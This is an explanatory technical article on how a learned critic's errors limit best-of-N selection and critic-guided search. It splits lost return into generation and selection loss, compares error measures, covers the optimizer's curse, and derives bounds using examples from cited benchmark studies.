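# How the error of a learned critic limits the solutions chosen or generated with it

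## What is lost when a learned critic chooses the solution?

A learned critic is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how good a candidate solution to a task is. Machine-learning papers call it a reward model, a verifier or a value function, depending on the setting. Critics are useful because a proper check is often slow, expensive or impossible when the system must choose. Few users would rate a hundred drafts of an email, and a programmer rarely has the test that would expose the bug. So the system scores the candidates with the critic and delivers the one with the highest score. Sometimes the critic is wrong, and the user gets a worse solution than the system could have delivered. How much worse depends on the size and kind of the critic's errors, and on how hard the system searches for high scores.

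Suppose a language model receives a bug report and writes several programs that might fix it. The model is the *generator*, the general term for anything that proposes candidates, such as a robot controller, a diffusion model or a search procedure. The critic reads and scores each program, and the system submits the one with the top score. Only then do hidden tests check whether the bug is gone. This example treats the test result as the *true return*, the quality the user wants, although real tests only approximate it. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) reports that unit tests from real code repositories are often too specific and occasionally unrelated to the issue.

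For a candidate $y$, let $r(y)$ be its true return and $\hat r(y)$ the critic's score. The *critic error* is $\hat r(y) - r(y)$, which is positive when the score is too high.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this set-up on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests. Three language models each wrote one patch per issue, and a fourth model scored the patches. The average patch succeeded 76.1% of the time and the top-scoring patch 78.2%. A perfect critic would have raised the success rate to 84.4%, so the real critic achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks with five attempts each, the success rate was 83.1% for the average attempt and 86.5% for the top-scoring one, and would have been 92.1% with a perfect critic.

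### Three ways to use the score

A learned critic changes the output least when it only picks from a finished pool of candidates. In *best-of-N*, the system draws N candidates independently from the generator, scores each one with the critic and returns the highest scorer. The distribution of candidates before the critic has any influence is the *base distribution*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Best-of-N can move only a limited distance from it, because any given program has N chances to be drawn and so is returned at most N times as often as the generator alone would produce it.

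A critic can also guide an attempt while it is in progress. *KARL* (2026) describes agents that answer questions by searching document collections, together with a small model that predicts from a partial attempt whether it will end in a correct answer. At every step, the agent writes two possible next steps and keeps the one with the higher predicted chance of success. The system repeats this search several times and combines the results. With 17 searches, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 59.6% to 70.4%. *MaxCode* (2026) similarly uses a learned value function to guide which program to expand next in a search for faster code. Choosing between two candidates can at most double a step's probability, but over 20 steps this can raise the probability of a sequence by a factor of up to about a million.

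Optimisation pressure is strongest when a system changes the candidates, or the generator itself, to raise the critic's score. It might edit one program repeatedly until it scores highly, or train the generator with the score as its reward so that high-scoring programs become more common. Kwok and colleagues added their critic's score to the ordinary reward when training a robot policy, which then reached the same success rates in a little over half the steps. The procedure itself doesn't limit how far the generator can drift from the base distribution. With enough drift, the score may keep rising while the true return falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

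### Splitting the loss in two

Let $\hat y$ be the delivered program and $y^\star$ the program to compare it with, normally the best achievable one. The *return lost*, or regret, is $r(y^\star) - r(\hat y)$. Now let $y_{\text{best}}$ be the best program in the pool. Adding and subtracting its return gives

$$r(y^\star) - r(\hat y) = \underbrace{r(y^\star) - r(y_{\text{best}})}_{\text{generation loss}} + \underbrace{r(y_{\text{best}}) - r(\hat y)}_{\text{selection loss}}.$$

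The *generation loss* is there because no candidate in the pool is as good as the best achievable solution. The *selection loss* is there because the critic did not pick the best candidate in the pool. The split is exact. (Against a weaker comparison, such as last year's model, the generation loss can be negative, since the pool may contain something better.)

Suppose the true return is the share of hidden tests a program passes, and that some program exists which passes them all. The generator writes five programs, and two different critics score them:

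| Program | True return | Critic 1: score | Critic 1: error | Critic 2: score | Critic 2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Critic 1 picks B, so the return lost is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. Of this, 0.20 is generation loss, because no candidate was better than A, and 0.20 is selection loss, because the system submitted B when A was available. Critic 2 picks A, so its selection loss is zero and only the generation loss of 0.20 remains.

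When tasks are pass or fail, generation loss is the share of tasks where the pool holds no correct program, and selection loss is the share where it holds one but the system submits a wrong one. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both with pools of 64 programs and a critic built from tests that a language model had written. Two of the systems it tested each failed on roughly a quarter of tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the HumanEval+ benchmark lost 5.7 points to generation and 21.4 to selection, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP lost 21.3 to generation and 4.0 to selection. A better critic would therefore help the first system much more than the second.

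More attempts reduce generation loss, but slowly when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If one attempt is correct with probability $p$, a pool of N independent attempts contains a correct program with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, the formula that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) starts from. At $p = 0.2$, five attempts give 67%. At $p = 0.01$, they give 5%, and it takes about 500 to get past 99%. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, made 500 attempts per task, and 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench still had no correct program. Most of those tasks must have a success rate far below 1% per attempt, and no critic could have chosen a correct program for any of them.

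What matters here is *coverage*: how much probability the base distribution gives to the solutions one wants to compete with. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the system with a target policy $\pi^\star$, meaning a distribution over good solutions, and measure coverage by the coefficient

$$C^{\pi^\star} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

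A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the target is always the same program and the generator writes it once in 100 attempts, the coefficient is 100. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) also uses a version that measures only the tail, which is the probability that a solution drawn from the target is at least M times as likely under the target as under the base distribution. Work on repeated sampling, including that of Galanti and colleagues, uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of tasks with a correct program in the pool.

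Galanti and colleagues let a model write the tests and examined why the system missed correct programs. At 500 attempts, the system lost 5.4 to 18.6 points, depending on the benchmark, because correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the generated tests. It lost another 4.3 to 7.7 points because the selection rule made poor use of results that did differ, and a better rule can recover only this second loss.

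*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) isolates the effect of critic error by keeping the pool of answers fixed while adding errors to the critic's verdicts. The pool held 32 answers from a small language model to each of 512 school maths questions. At least one answer was right for 77.2% of the questions, so generation loss was 22.8 points throughout. An exact verifier added no selection loss. Flipping one verdict in ten at random lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping three in ten lowered it to 28.7%, not far above the 20.9% from choosing an answer at random. Even a 10% error rate can cause a large loss when most of the answers are wrong. For example, if two of the 32 answers are right, a verifier with that error rate accepts on average 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so a random choice among those is usually wrong.

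Hou then used the same faulty verifier as a training reward, with almost no loss. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the attainable gain, while picking kept 57%. Training averages over many scored answers, so random mistakes tend to cancel, whereas a pick depends on the single highest score. Systematic mistakes don't cancel, and training with a verifier that checked only the answer's format kept 30% and 16% of the gain. Optimizing harder against a critic therefore doesn't necessarily increase the loss, which also depends on the kind of error.

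### Measuring how wrong a critic is

The strictest measure is the *uniform error*, the largest absolute error over all candidates:

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \max_y |\hat r(y) - r(y)|.$$

The largest error on any program is 0.15 for critic 1 in the table and 0.40 for critic 2. The selection loss can never exceed twice this error, but in practice nobody can check every program a language model might write to find it.

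The *average error* is the mean squared error over candidates from the base distribution, which is the measure Huang and colleagues use:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r(y))^2\right].$$

Developers can estimate this one by sampling programs and testing them. If the five programs in the table are equally likely, its value is 0.0095 for critic 1 and 0.069 for critic 2.

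The third measure ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. Let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $r(y) > r(y')$, one half if they tie and 0 otherwise. Sriraman and Block define the *pairwise ordering error* as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_r(y,y')|\,\right].$$

Ignoring ties, this is the chance that the critic ranks two randomly drawn programs in the wrong order. Critic 1 misorders one of the table's ten pairs, A and B, while Critic 2 misorders none.

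Critic 2 is far worse on the first two measures but still makes the better choice. Its scores are half the true returns, and halving every score does not change which one is highest. This is Sriraman and Block's main objection to using squared error to judge critics for best-of-N. They also construct the opposite case, where many candidates have nearly equal true returns and the critic adds a small random error that is still larger than the gaps between them. However small that error is, the critic wrongly orders a quarter of the pairs of these candidates. The user would hardly notice, because swapping two nearly equal programs barely changes the true return.

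Uniform and average error can differ just as much. Suppose a critic scores every program exactly, except for one kind of broken program that passes no tests but gets a score of 1. If the generator writes this kind once in 1,000 attempts, the critic's average error is 0.001 and its uniform error is 1. A pool of five programs contains a broken one only about 0.5% of the time, so the critic nearly always chooses the best program available. A pool of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and the critic then chooses a broken program unless the pool also contains a perfect one, which would tie with it.

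Published evaluations mostly report some form of ordering accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy. Best-of-N accuracy is stricter because a critic fails if it ranks even one rival above the best response. Critic 1, for example, orders 90% of pairs correctly but still picks the wrong program. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy also depends on which pairs the evaluator chooses, so a benchmark built from other models' outputs can misrepresent a critic's accuracy on the outputs it will face.

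*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh and a co-author, 2026) gives an example of critics that learn the wrong comparison. Its critics learn to tell which goals a given action leads to, and the standard versions did this almost perfectly on eight simulated navigation and manipulation tasks (0.96 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). But an agent choosing what to do needs to rank actions for a fixed goal. In a simpler problem where an exact formula gives every true value, the standard critic's choice among 256 actions had an average selection loss of 0.978, compared with 0.570 for a random choice. A normalised version had a loss of 0.644, but its results varied widely between runs, so it may have been no worse than chance. A critic that had learned from graded values had a loss of 0.078.

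A critic's success at picking solutions may be a poor guide to its value for other uses. Shum and colleagues compared two critics of coding agents that improved best-of-N by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The better one was more reliable at scoring correct attempts above incorrect ones across the whole range, by 0.095 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. It was also three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual share of correct attempts. Training uses every score, whereas picking needs only the top of the ranking to be right. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy is a strong guide to best-of-N performance but is necessary and not sufficient for success in training.

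### When the solution takes many steps

Steering and training usually involve a sequence of choices, and the theory of sequential decisions has standard words for these.

A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Kwok and colleagues use the history of the interaction so far as the state for a coding agent. *ARIADNE* (2026), a system for programming contests, uses the current draft and a shared store of constraints, counterexamples and repair notes.

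An *action* is one step from a state to the next, such as a code edit or a tool call. The designer decides how big a step is. In KARL, everything the model writes in one turn counts as a single action.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model that works step by step is a policy, so in this setting "policy" and "generator" mean the same thing.

The *horizon* $H$ is the number of actions before the task ends or the budget runs out. KARL's agents had up to 200 steps on their longest tasks. Picking one finished program from a pool has $H = 1$.

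The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its original value. The weights on all future steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in this case. This sum serves as a rough horizon for tasks with no fixed end.

The true return of a whole sequence is the sum of its rewards, discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1. A critic of unfinished work predicts the *value* of a state, which is the average return from that state onward if a given policy continues the work. A half-written program may have a high value if a strong model will finish it and a low value if a weak one will, so a critic that is accurate for one generator can be wrong about the same draft when another will finish it.

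## How much can be lost when the critic picks from a fixed set?

Once the generator has written its candidates, the generation loss is fixed, and the critic affects only the selection loss. A simple limit on the selection loss holds for any set of candidates and any kind of critic.

### At most twice the largest error

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute critic error in the pool, which cannot exceed the uniform error $\varepsilon_\infty$ over all possible candidates. Adding and subtracting the scores of the best candidate and the winner splits the selection loss into three parts:

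$$r(y_{\text{best}}) - r(\hat y) = \underbrace{r(y_{\text{best}}) - \hat r(y_{\text{best}})}_{\le\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\hat r(y_{\text{best}}) - \hat r(\hat y)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{\hat r(\hat y) - r(\hat y)}_{\le\, \varepsilon}.$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because the system picks the candidate with the highest score. So the selection loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. The proof requires no assumptions about the generator or how the errors arose. In statistical learning theory, the same argument limits how much can be lost by choosing a classifier by its error on a sample.

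Two candidates are enough to reach the limit. Suppose program A has a true return of 0.80 and program B has 0.60, and the critic scores A 0.10 too low and B 0.10 too high. Both score 0.70. If the system breaks the tie in favour of B, it loses 0.20, exactly twice the largest error, so no multiple of $\varepsilon$ smaller than two can bound the loss for every pool. The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If B's true return is 0.61 and its score is 0.71, B wins outright and the system loses 0.19.

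For most pools, the actual loss is far below the limit. In the earlier table of five programs, critic 1 had a largest error of 0.15, which gives a limit of 0.30, and choosing with it lost 0.20. Critic 2 had a largest error of 0.40, which gives a limit of 0.80, but choosing with it lost nothing.

### Errors that all candidates share

Critic 2 scored every program too low, and an error that affects all candidates equally cannot change which one wins. Write $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ for the critic error. Rearranging the equation above gives

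$$r(y_{\text{best}}) - r(\hat y) = e(\hat y) - e(y_{\text{best}}) - \left[\hat r(\hat y) - \hat r(y_{\text{best}})\right] \le \max_y e(y) - \min_y e(y),$$

where the maximum and minimum run over the pool. The bracket is the winner's lead in score, which is never negative. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, state this limit for robot plans that a learned simulator scores: the loss cannot exceed the range of the errors. If a critic adds 0.3 to every score, the range stays the same.

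For critic 1, the winner's error was +0.15 and the best program's was −0.10. The difference is 0.25, and subtracting the winner's score lead of 0.05 gives the actual loss of 0.20. For critic 2, the range of errors is 0.30, which is a tighter limit than 0.80 but still above the true loss of zero. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the winner unchanged, so the range of errors in the transformed scores also limits the loss. Doubling critic 2's scores removes every error and lowers the limit to zero.

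Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, measured how far errors cancel in practice. A *world model* is a learned simulator. Running a robot's policy inside it gives a predicted total reward, or *return*, so the world model is the critic and the policies are the candidates. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker, and compared the predicted returns with the real ones. For the walker, the best real return was 171.0 and no prediction exceeded 136.5, so the world model underestimated the best policy's return by at least 34.5.

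The ranking was much more accurate than the values. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.80 for the walker and 0.96 for the cheetah. Ignoring ties, about 90% and 98% of pairs were in the right order. The errors of two policies from the same training run differed by only about a tenth of the sum of their absolute sizes for the walker, and by about two thirds for the cheetah.

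Choosing policies with the world model nevertheless led to a larger loss on the walker than on the cheetah. With pools of 8 to 32 policies, the average loss on a normalised scale was 0.069 for the walker and 0.0004 for the cheetah. Cancellation removes only a fraction of the error, and the tenth that remains of a large error can still be larger than the two thirds that remain of a small one.

These limits depend on the true returns, so nobody can compute them from the scores alone. Ariq and Ahmad tried to certify choices with a few real trials, using confidence intervals for the difference between two policies' errors. With eight trials per comparison, the most they allowed, the intervals contained the true differences more than 99% of the time. But the intervals were so wide that they certified a winner in only 13.2% of cheetah pools and in none of the walker pools.

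### When the best candidate is clearly ahead

Nothing is lost in selection if the best candidate's true return exceeds every other candidate's by more than $2\varepsilon$. The best candidate then scores at least $r(y_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$, and every other candidate scores at most its own true return plus $\varepsilon$, which is less than $r(y_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that once the error is below half the gap between the best and second-best returns, making the critic more accurate doesn't change the choice.

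Pass-or-fail tasks have the largest gaps in true return. Suppose every correct program has a true return of 1 and every wrong one has 0. If all the critic's errors are smaller than 0.5, correct programs score above 0.5 and wrong ones below it, so the system always picks a correct program if the pool has one. This guarantee doesn't cover Hou's faulty verifier, which flipped some of its verdicts. A flipped verdict is an error of 1, which makes the limit of $2\varepsilon$ equal to 2, and that rules nothing out because the loss can't exceed 1.

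When gaps vary from task to task, the margin condition gives a better average limit than $2\varepsilon$. Take two candidates whose true returns differ by $g$. A wrong choice costs $g$, and it can happen only if $g \le 2\varepsilon$. Averaged over tasks, the loss is therefore at most

$$2\varepsilon \cdot \Pr(0 < g \le 2\varepsilon).$$

Mistakes are more likely when the gap $g$ is small, but they also lose less. Farahmand assumes that small gaps are rare, meaning that $\Pr(0 < g \le t) \le c\,t^{\zeta}$ for some constants $c$ and $\zeta$. The limit on the average loss is then $c\,(2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta}$. For example, if gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both constants are 1. An error of 0.1 then gives a limit of 0.04 instead of 0.20, and halving the error cuts the limit to a quarter.

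Farahmand illustrated the effect on a simulated chain of 500 states, where each round of computation improved the critic. After $k$ rounds, the critic's largest error had shrunk roughly in proportion to $0.95^k$, and the lost return had shrunk roughly in proportion to $0.95^{1.85k}$. After 50 rounds, these factors are 0.077 and 0.009. The agent made many choices in a row, which adds a further factor to the bound but doesn't remove the advantage of clear gaps.

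### Disappointment and return lost

*Disappointment* is the winner's score minus its true return, which is the critic's error on the winner. A user who sees that the winning program scored 0.90 may expect a return of about 0.90, and if the return is 0.70, the disappointment is 0.20, whether or not a better program was available. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the highest estimate produces disappointment on average, even when no single estimate is biased.

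Suppose the critic is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed set of true returns, each candidate's error averages zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the curse that rests on two comparisons:

$$\hat r(\hat y) - r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - r(y_{\text{best}}) \;\ge\; \hat r(y_{\text{best}}) - r(y_{\text{best}}).$$

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true return than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no candidate has a higher score than the winner. The last expression is the error of one particular candidate, so it averages zero, and the average disappointment therefore cannot be negative.

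The same inequalities also limit the selection loss, which equals the first expression minus the second. Since the second cannot be negative on average with an unbiased critic, the average selection loss is at most the average disappointment. This limit is convenient because a developer can measure disappointment by testing only the winners.

The disappointment can still be much larger than the return lost. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85, but no return is lost because the options are equally good. With ten such options, the average disappointment grows to 1.54 and the loss is still zero.

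Smith and Winkler then gave the three options different true values, $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$. The disappointment figures in their original article were too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. At $\Delta = 1$, for instance, the figure rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The table shows the corrected figures alongside the average return lost, which is calculated from the same assumptions.

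| Separation $\Delta$ | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment | Average return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options differ more in value. The return lost first rises and then falls, because a wrong choice loses nothing when the options are equal, and the critic rarely makes one when their values are far apart.

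Errors that the candidates share reduce disappointment too. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the winner looks better than it is. If the errors always move together, the winner's estimate is too high or too low equally often, so there is no disappointment on average. A constant offset is different because it biases the critic. Subtracting 5 from every score can turn disappointment into a pleasant surprise, but it doesn't change the return lost.

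### A Gaussian example

Candidates usually differ in quality, and their number also matters. Suppose each candidate's true return is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the critic adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2, half from true return and half from error, so a candidate that scores $s$ has an average true return of $s/2$.

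Let $m_N$ be the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws, which is the average true return of the best candidate in the pool. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the highest score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$. The true return of the candidate with that score averages half as much, $m_N/\sqrt{2}$.

| Candidates | Best true return | Winner's score | Winner's true return | Selection loss |
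|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

A hundred candidates with this critic give the same average return as 16 with a perfect one. The winner's return keeps rising with the size of the pool, although the selection loss and the disappointment rise too. (Heavier-tailed errors can stop or reverse the improvement.)

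With a different error variance $\sigma^2$, the winner's true return is $\rho\, m_N$, where $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ is the correlation between scores and true returns. Choosing with the critic gives a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect critic would give, whatever the number of candidates. This fraction is 71% in the table and falls to 50% if the error variance is 3.

The example also shows how loose the range limit is when errors are random. With 16 candidates, the largest error exceeds the smallest by 3.53 on average, almost seven times the actual loss. The loss reaches the limit only if the critic's most negative error falls on the best candidate and its most positive error falls on the candidate it picks, which seldom happens when errors are independent.

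Halving every score in this example removes the average disappointment, because $s/2$ is the average true return of a candidate that scores $s$. The same candidate still wins, so the selection loss doesn't change. A lack of disappointment therefore isn't evidence of good choices. The limit on loss from the previous section no longer applies, because halved scores underrate good candidates and overrate bad ones, which makes the critic biased in the sense used there. Critics trained to minimise squared error tend towards scores like these, since the average true return is the prediction with the smallest squared error.

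Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian version of this correction, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value. It can improve the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose candidate A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and candidate B scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected scores are $2.0/2 = 1.0$ and $1.6/1.25 = 1.28$, so the system should choose B. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions and that their source is often unclear. For a learned critic, supplying them requires knowing how unreliable the critic is on each candidate.

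### Only the order within the pool matters

A critic that selects candidates has to compare several attempts at the same task. Evaluations often mix tasks, so a critic can score well by recognising which tasks are easy. But difficulty is the same for every attempt at a task, so, like an error that all candidates share, it doesn't affect which one the critic chooses.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a clear case in language models that solve maths problems. Earlier work had trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer would turn out right. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one. Bulut splits it according to whether the two attempts belong to the same problem:

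$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. It is usually small. With 100 problems and ten attempts at each, five of them correct, $\lambda$ is 1%. With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, so the test contains no information about selection.

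Bulut rebuilt one published probe using 128 problems with 256 recorded attempts each. After the model had written four tokens (word fragments), the probe predicted whether an attempt would succeed with an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the same probe scored 0.496 within problems, no better than chance. A score based only on how often the other attempts at a problem succeeded reached 0.981 on the pooled test, but it would be close to useless as a critic for best-of-N. Bulut also trained a probe specifically on differences within problems. It was at chance after four tokens and peaked at 0.556 after 32, with most of the signal in three problems.

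### Critics trained on the wrong comparison

The critics that Singh tested had a similar fault. They could tell almost perfectly which goals an action leads to, but they ranked actions for a fixed goal poorly. Such critics are called *contrastive* because their training contrasts a goal that the robot later reached with unrelated goals. A direct move and a long detour may both make the goal easy to recognise, so a critic can get a near-perfect AUROC on goal retrieval and still prefer the detour.

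In theory the two comparisons agree. With unlimited data and perfect training, the standard critic's score for situation $s$, action $a$ and goal $g$ would be

$$f^\star(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} + c,$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ measures how likely the robot is to be at the goal later, with less weight on the distant future. For a fixed goal, $p(g)$ and $c$ are the same for every action and cancel, so the score ranks actions correctly for the policy that produced the data. A real critic has finite data and imperfect training. The guarantee also doesn't cover the common cosine version, which keeps scores between −1 and 1 and so cannot generally match the formula.

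In Singh's simpler problem with exact values, an agent makes one move on a plane, and its return is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The training data contained only moves up to 0.40 long, and every goal was within 0.24 of the start, so the ideal move was always within the range of lengths in the data. The generator proposed 256 candidates per decision, and 71% of them were longer than any move in the data. All critics chose from the same candidates. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs.

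| How the move was chosen | Average selection loss | Moves longer than any in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Value-trained critic | 0.078 ± 0.053 | 1% |
| At random | 0.570 | 71% |
| Contrastive, cosine | 0.644 ± 0.346 | 60% |
| Contrastive, cosine with added value training | 0.856 ± 0.236 | 78% |
| Contrastive, raw score | 0.978 ± 0.106 | 94% |

The loss is how much further from the goal the agent ended up than the best candidate would have taken it. With the raw critic's score, the loss was almost a full unit, even though no goal was more than a quarter of a unit away. The raw critic did worse than chance mostly because it overrated long moves that were not in its training data. The critic trained on graded values nearly always chose a move like those it was trained on.

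Singh then tested the critics in PointMaze, a simulated maze with a point-like robot, where a generator trained on recorded behaviour proposed 64 actions for each decision. Exact values were not available, so Singh used three separately trained value models as the judge, and kept the 688 of 1,500 decisions where the judge's scores for the actions differed by clearly more than the three models disagreed. Kendall's $\tau$ between critic and judge was 0.90 for the value-trained critic, 0.41 for the raw one, 0.37 for the mixed one and 0.23 for the cosine one. On a scale where 0 is the action the judge scored highest and 1 is the average candidate, their losses, in the same order, were 0.04, 0.66, 0.76 and 1.15, so the cosine critic's choices were worse than the average candidate.

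These figures are biased in favour of the value-trained critic, because the judge learned by the same general method. The comparison is still informative about the contrastive critics, and it agrees with the exact results from the plane. A retrieval benchmark would have favoured the wrong critic, because on PointMaze the value-trained critic scored 0.889 on retrieval and the raw critic scored 0.967.

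A further test separated the effect of the training method from that of the network design. Value training raised the raw critic's $\tau$ from 0.41 to 0.70 without changing its design. Giving the contrastive critic the value-trained critic's larger network raised its $\tau$ only to 0.46. Most of the improvement therefore came from the graded training signal.

The differences shrank when Singh had the simulated robot carry out the actions. From each of 102 saved situations in PointMaze, the robot took one action chosen by a critic, then followed a policy that was the same for all critics. Reaching the goal after $T$ steps earned a return of $0.99^T$. Compared with picking a candidate at random, using the value-trained critic raised the return by 0.012, the raw one by 0.007 and the mixed one by 0.005, while the cosine one gave no improvement. For a goal 50 steps away, arriving one step earlier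 adds about 0.006, so the largest gain is worth roughly two steps. The value-trained critic's lead of 0.005 over the raw one was within the margin of error, but its leads over the mixed and cosine critics were not.

In two harder mazes, none of the critics did detectably better than picking a candidate at random. A single poor action does little harm if a reasonable policy takes over immediately. This test changed only one action per attempt, so it doesn't show how much worse the robot would do if the same critic chose every step.

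## What can be guaranteed when the critic is accurate only on average?

The limit of twice the largest error is of little use for programs or essays, where nobody knows the critic's largest error. Training instead reduces an average error, the mean squared error over the base distribution. Developers draw candidates from the generator, label them with true returns or human preferences, and fit the critic to the labels.

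Rare candidates have almost no effect on the critic's mean squared error. Suppose a generator writes a certain kind of broken program once in 100,000 attempts, and a developer labels 10,000 programs. There is a 90% chance that the labelled sample contains none of this kind, in which case the critic's score for it depends on how the network generalises from other programs. Even if that score is 1 and the true return is 0, the mean squared error rises by only 0.00001. But best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so a rare kind with an inflated score appears far more often among its picks than in the training data. A guarantee therefore requires a limit on how much selection can increase the frequency of such candidates.

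### How selection magnifies the average error

Let $\pi$ be the distribution of delivered solutions, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which selection raises the probability of candidate $y$. As before, $e(y)$ is the critic error and $\varepsilon^2$ its mean square over the base distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,|e(y)|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w(y)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)^2]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}.$$

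The equality is a *change of measure*, which rewrites an average over delivered solutions as a weighted average over the base distribution. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares. The mean square of $w$ over the base distribution equals its average over delivered solutions, which is the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ with the delivered distribution in place of the target.

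Best-of-N raises no candidate's probability more than N-fold, so $w$ never exceeds N and neither does its average. The average error on the delivered candidate is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

(If no two candidates tie, the coefficient is exactly $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. That lowers the limit by a factor of about 1.4 but doesn't change how it grows.)

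The earlier critic overrated only one kind of broken program, which appeared once in 1,000 candidates, and its mean squared error was 0.001. With five candidates, the limit on the winner's average error is 0.07, while the actual average error is at most 0.005. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is 1 and the actual average error can reach 0.63. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead derives a limit on the loss of best-of-N that grows with the critic's largest error. For this critic the largest error is 1, the whole range of returns, so the average error is much more informative for small pools.

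The critics that come closest to the limit overrate one kind of candidate, which the generator writes about once in N attempts. Overrating that kind by $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the critic's mean squared error to the allowed $\varepsilon^2$, even if it scores everything else correctly. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the critic can overrate a one-in-100 candidate by 0.1, or a one-in-10,000 candidate by 1, and its mean squared error will still be only 0.0001.

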